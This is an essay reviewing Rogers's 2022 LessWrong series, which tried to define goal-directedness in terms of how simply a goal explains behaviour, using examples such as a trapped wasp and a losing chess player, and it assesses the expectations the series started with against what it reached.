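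Rogers already saw how continuity might fail. Suppose an agent picks objects, apparently at random, from a set that all look identical. If the ones it takes share a hidden property, a simple goal explains every choice. Learning a single fact about the objects could then make a seemingly aimless agent look goal-directed.

One more expectation came up only in the comments, when a reader suggested that goal-directedness might include the ability to avoid predators and other obstacles. Rogers didn't want to tie having a goal to being good at reaching it. A zebra that swims across a river as fast as it can should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

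### What makes one explanation better than another

In February, Rogers tried to define "better explained" precisely and divided it into accuracy, power and simplicity. Each turned out to have several possible measures.

An accurate explanation predicts what the agent does. But suppose one explanation predicts the agent's exact path, but always one step late, while another is exactly right half the time and occasionally far off. Which is more accurate depends on how we measure the distance between the predicted path and the actual one.

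A powerful explanation predicts a lot. If a charged particle moves through a vertical magnetic field, gravity explains its vertical motion well but explains little about its horizontal motion. An explanation can also lack power because it works only under certain conditions, and measuring this limitation requires a complete list of the conditions that might matter.

The simplicity of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a language has single instructions for multiplying by 8 and by 3. Multiplying by 8 then takes one instruction, and multiplying by 9 takes two. In a language that can only multiply by 2 and by 3, multiplying by 8 takes three instructions and multiplying by 9 still takes two, so multiplying by 9 is now simpler.

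Rogers planned to plot the best accuracy that goals can achieve at each level of complexity, and compare this curve with the curve for other kinds of explanation. For a goal-directed agent, even short descriptions of goals should predict its behaviour well.

### The wasp and the losing chess player

A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water is surely after the sugar, but an ideal sugar collector would stay out of the trap. Comparing the two therefore fails to identify the wasp's goal. In February, Rogers suggested asking instead how much reward the wasp's actual behaviour earns under each possible goal.

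By March 2022, Rogers had found that this wasn't enough (*Goal-directedness*). Wanting sugar explains the flight tolerably well, but wanting to be in the trap explains it better. Similarly, the best explanation of a chess player who usually loses might be that they are trying to lose.

Rogers gives no figures, so suppose the player wins 30% of games and loses 70%. If a goal scores 1 for each game that achieves it and 0 for each game that doesn't, the goal of winning averages 0.3 and the goal of losing averages 0.7. Against a weaker opponent, the same player might win 80% of games, and by the formula they would now count as trying to win. The zebra example has the same problem, because the result depends on the opposition.

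One possible fix is to measure how hard each result is to achieve by accident, as Kosoy's later measure does. For the calculation below, suppose that one in a million random ways of playing wins at least 30% of games against this opponent, while nearly all lose at least 70%, and that one in 1,024 random ways of flying leads into the trap.

| Possible goal | Score for achieving it | Bits, compared with random behaviour |
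|---|---|---|
| Player wants to win | 0.3 | About 20 |
| Player wants to lose | 0.7 | About 0 |
| Wasp wants to bring sugar to the nest | 0 | 0 |
| Wasp wants to be in the trap | 1 | 10 |

This corrects the verdict on the chess player but not the one on the wasp. The player does much better than chance at winning, though not well enough to beat a stronger opponent. The wasp brings no sugar home, and any random flight does at least as well as that. Its trouble is a false belief about the trap, which no comparison with random flights can reveal. (An experimenter could find out by offering an empty trap and an open dish of syrup.)

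### Adding the agent's limits

Rogers's repair was to let an explanation include the agent's limits as well as its goal. There are three kinds:

- Imperfect reasoning. A chess program may be able to examine only so many positions per move, or may judge positions just by counting pieces.
- Limited knowledge. A player in a dice game can't see the other players' dice, and a robot may have a poor camera.
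- Inaccurate beliefs. The agent may be wrong about how the world works, for instance about which actions are possible.

The explanation now contains two models of the world, the observer's own and the one it attributes to the agent. In the observer's model, a wasp almost never escapes from a trap, while in the wasp's model it probably will. If the trap holds ten times as much sugar as a flower and the wasp "thinks" it has a 90% chance of getting out, the trap is worth nine flowers to it. Given the wasp's goal of bringing food to the nest, the observer can then predict that it will fly in.

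The same idea explains some caution that looks foolish. In Rogers's example, nutritious berries are worth 2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100. If the animal can't tell them apart and three bushes in a hundred are poisonous, an average berry is worth 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 100, or about −1.1. The animal is therefore sensible to avoid them all, even though an observer can see that most are nutritious.

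But the assessment now also depends on the observer's model. Rogers imagines a chess program that treats its two knights as different pieces. It has memorized how to win from certain positions but fails to recognize them when the wrong knight is on the board, so it looks like a weak player with a strange false belief. After many games, an observer might realize that it is expertly playing a variant of chess in which the two knights really are different. Rogers accepts that such assessments depend on the chosen model. Rajcic and Søgaard later based part of their argument against objective measurement on similar choices.

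### Four ways to explain anything

Every limit makes it easier to excuse behaviour that doesn't fit the goal. Shah had shown that a sufficiently complicated goal can explain any behaviour. After a suggestion from Shimi, Rogers conjectured that any other part of an explanation can do the same if it is complicated enough, even when the goal and everything else stay simple. The table applies this conjecture to the losing chess player, with new examples.

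| Complicated part | Explanation of the lost games | Status in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The player wanted exactly the games that they played | Shah had proved it |
| Beliefs about how the world works | The player wants to win, but at a variant of chess in which these moves were good | Conjecture |
| Knowledge of the situation | The player wants to win, but misread the board before each bad move | Conjecture |
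| Reasoning | The player wants to win, but overlooked exactly the replies that beat them | Mostly follows from an argument by Armstrong |

The change that let the definition count the wasp as wanting sugar also created three new ways for everything to satisfy the definition. Some of these explanations barely involve the goal. For example, a detailed enough account of how the player picks moves predicts the games whatever goal we attach to it. Rogers thought this might be the central problem of the subject. An agent clearly depends on its goal if it pursues the goal perfectly, and clearly doesn't if it ignores the goal, but Rogers found it hard to rank the cases in between.

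If the conjecture is right, only simplicity can exclude the silly explanations. Rogers decided to count how far the agent's model departs from the observer's, along with the limits on knowledge and reasoning, but not the length of the observer's model, because all the explanations share it. This required a way to measure complexity.

### Complex relative to what?

Rogers had expected to find a suitable existing measure, but none fit. Shimi advised against patching them together and suggested first working out what complexity is. The resulting post, published in July, covers topology, algebra, logic and computing. It describes complexity as the number of simple pieces it takes to build something.

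The number depends on which pieces count as simple, how they may be combined and how much weight each piece gets. A straight line is simple if we build curves by adding powers of *x* but complicated if we build them by adding waves, and the reverse is true of a sine wave.

One standard way to remove this dependence is to measure how quickly complexity grows along a sequence of longer and longer cases. This works well for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't help with a wasp, because a single explanation has no growth rate.

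The August post also discusses how to define the complexity of one thing *given* another, which Rogers needed to say how far the wasp's model departs from the observer's. "Given" can mean several things. Suppose we already have a random string of 100 zeros and ones and want the same string written twice. A program that can read the string needs only a short instruction to copy it, while one that can only add to the end has to contain all 100 digits itself. The complexity differs by nearly 100 bits between these two meanings.

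Rogers ended the technical work there. The grant had run out, but Rogers expected to finish the project as a hobby in the coming months and put the pieces together in later posts. No such posts seem to have appeared. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page collects posts on the subject from as late as April 2026, but none by Rogers after August 2022. The series page, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, still calls the series an "ongoing attempt".

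### The expectations and the outcome

| Expectation in January 2022 | Position by August 2022 |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness is a matter of degree | Rogers was more confident of this |
| The score is roughly continuous | Untested, but the two knights suggest that a change of model can reverse a verdict |
| Shah's twitching robot causes no problems | The construction behind it had become one of four |
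| Goal-directedness is mostly independent of competence | Better supported, since an explanation could now include the agent's limits |
| There is a numerical definition for at least one standard model | Not reached |

In February Rogers had already conceded that goal-directedness has some link with competence. An agent that has a goal but no idea how to reach it may act more or less at random, and an observer then can't tell that it has a goal.

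In the January post, Rogers defined goal-directedness by what explains behaviour more *simply* and listed several worries about explanations, but didn't ask how to measure simplicity. The two posts about complexity later took up more than half of the series, 49 of 91 minutes by LessWrong's estimates of reading time. The omission may be the most useful thing about the January post, because without that record Rogers could easily have believed afterwards that simplicity had always looked like the hard part.

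The record is less useful for judging the expectations themselves, because most are too vague to be clearly wrong. Rogers treated the difficulty with intermediate cases as support for the belief that the line between goal-directed behaviour and everything else is blurry. The difficulty could equally have been a sign that explanations are the wrong basis for a definition, and Rogers didn't specify in the January post what would have counted against the belief. A better record would include verdicts on particular cases and probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the final definition will count the wasp as wanting sugar.

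The wasp example is good evidence that trying to formalize a concept can expose a real conflict. Rogers wanted goals to be separate from competence, and also wanted to define them by how well they explain behaviour. The two requirements were compatible in prose, because anyone explaining a wasp's behaviour will allow for its mistakes without being told to, but the formula didn't account for them. Formalization was only partly responsible for exposing the conflict, since the requirement about competence came from an ordinary conversation in the comments before there was any formula.

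The missing definition is harder to interpret. The concept may resist definition, the money may have run out too soon, or the approach may have been too ambitious. Excessive ambition seems likely to be part of the explanation. Rogers had hoped to compute scores in toy examples, but none of the five posts does so, and Shimi had himself warned against looking for the most general setting. Two years later, MacDermott and colleagues published a measure that can be computed in Markov decision processes, so the hope of computing scores was realistic, though their measure isn't continuous in the way Rogers wanted.

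One case also can't separate the effect of formalizing from the effect of having a good supervisor. Under Wentworth's rules for facilitators, Shimi couldn't have suggested that beliefs might explain anything, or that Rogers should rethink complexity from the beginning. Both suggestions changed the project, and nobody knows what Rogers would have found without them, or if the two had instead spent seven months discussing goal-directedness in plain English.
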